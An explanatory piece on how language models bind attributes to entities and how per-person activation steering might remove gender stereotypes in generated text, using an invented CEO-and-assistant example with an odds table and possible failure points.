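Language models can track which attributes belong to which entity. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that when a model reads about a green square and a blue circle, it attaches matching vectors, called binding IDs, to each shape and its colour. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and Llama families.

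Part of this signal represents the order in which a text mentions things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) altered that part, and the models swapped the attributes of the things described. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) similarly changed which answer Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B retrieved from a text.

So a text counterpart to the mask is plausible, but the signals are spread across layers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) located the information for two of its three retrieval mechanisms in layers 12 to 19 and for the third in layers 6 to 12. All of these results concern simple facts, such as which object is in which box, so it is an inference that they extend to steering a person's gender.

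### "The CEO spoke to the assistant"

As an invented example, suppose a language model continues this sentence and makes the CEO a woman 20% of the time and the assistant a woman 80% of the time. The odds of a woman are then 1 to 4 for the CEO and 4 to 1 for the assistant.

Whole-output steering adds the same vector at every token. If it multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, a factor of 4 brings the CEO to an even chance but raises the assistant's to 94%. No single push can balance both, because the assistant's odds always remain 16 times the CEO's. Choosing the direction at random for each story gives the following results, if the two genders are otherwise independent:

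| Factor by which steering changes the odds | CEO is a woman | Assistant is a woman | Stereotype score | Both have the same gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 20% | 80% | 60 | 32% |
| 4 | 28% | 72% | 44 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 5 | 94% |

The stereotype disappears only when steering is strong enough to give both people the same gender in nearly every story. This creates an extra problem in text, because a sentence such as "She told her that she was leaving" does not make clear who is leaving.

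A text version of per-person steering could work as follows:

1. A program finds the words "CEO" and "assistant" in the prompt and draws a gender for each.
2. At a middle layer, it adds the male or female vector only at the position of the matching word.
3. The model writes the continuation. Before it writes a pronoun, attention brings in information from the word that the pronoun refers to, including the added gender.
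4. The program repeats the second step at each new mention, such as "the boss".

If every steering attempt worked, a language model's expected stereotype score would be zero, as it would be for images. Nobody appears to have tried this, but existing findings suggest where it could fail.

A steering vector meant for one person in a text could also affect another. Most language models process text from left to right, so when "CEO" comes before "assistant", the vector for "assistant" can take in information from "CEO" but not the reverse. Making the CEO a woman might therefore also change the assistant's gender.

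A steering vector might never reach the pronoun if it is added at too late a layer of a language model. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, blocking attention in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%, which suggests that later words collect much of their information in those layers and that a vector added above them could miss the pronoun.

The vector could also be wrong for that position. Cyberey and colleagues computed theirs at the point where a model is about to name a gender, which is a different task from representing the word "CEO". Braun found only modest similarity between vectors recorded before an answer and those recorded just after it, and suggests that the model computes different things at the two positions.

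Later mentions are even harder, because the program has to work out whether "he" means the CEO or the assistant, and detect when "adjusted his tie" or "called her husband" has already suggested a gender. A large steering push might also disturb the binding signals and cause the model to write that the assistant gives the orders. A test would therefore need readers, or a reliable program, to check who does what in each story before counting anyone's gender.
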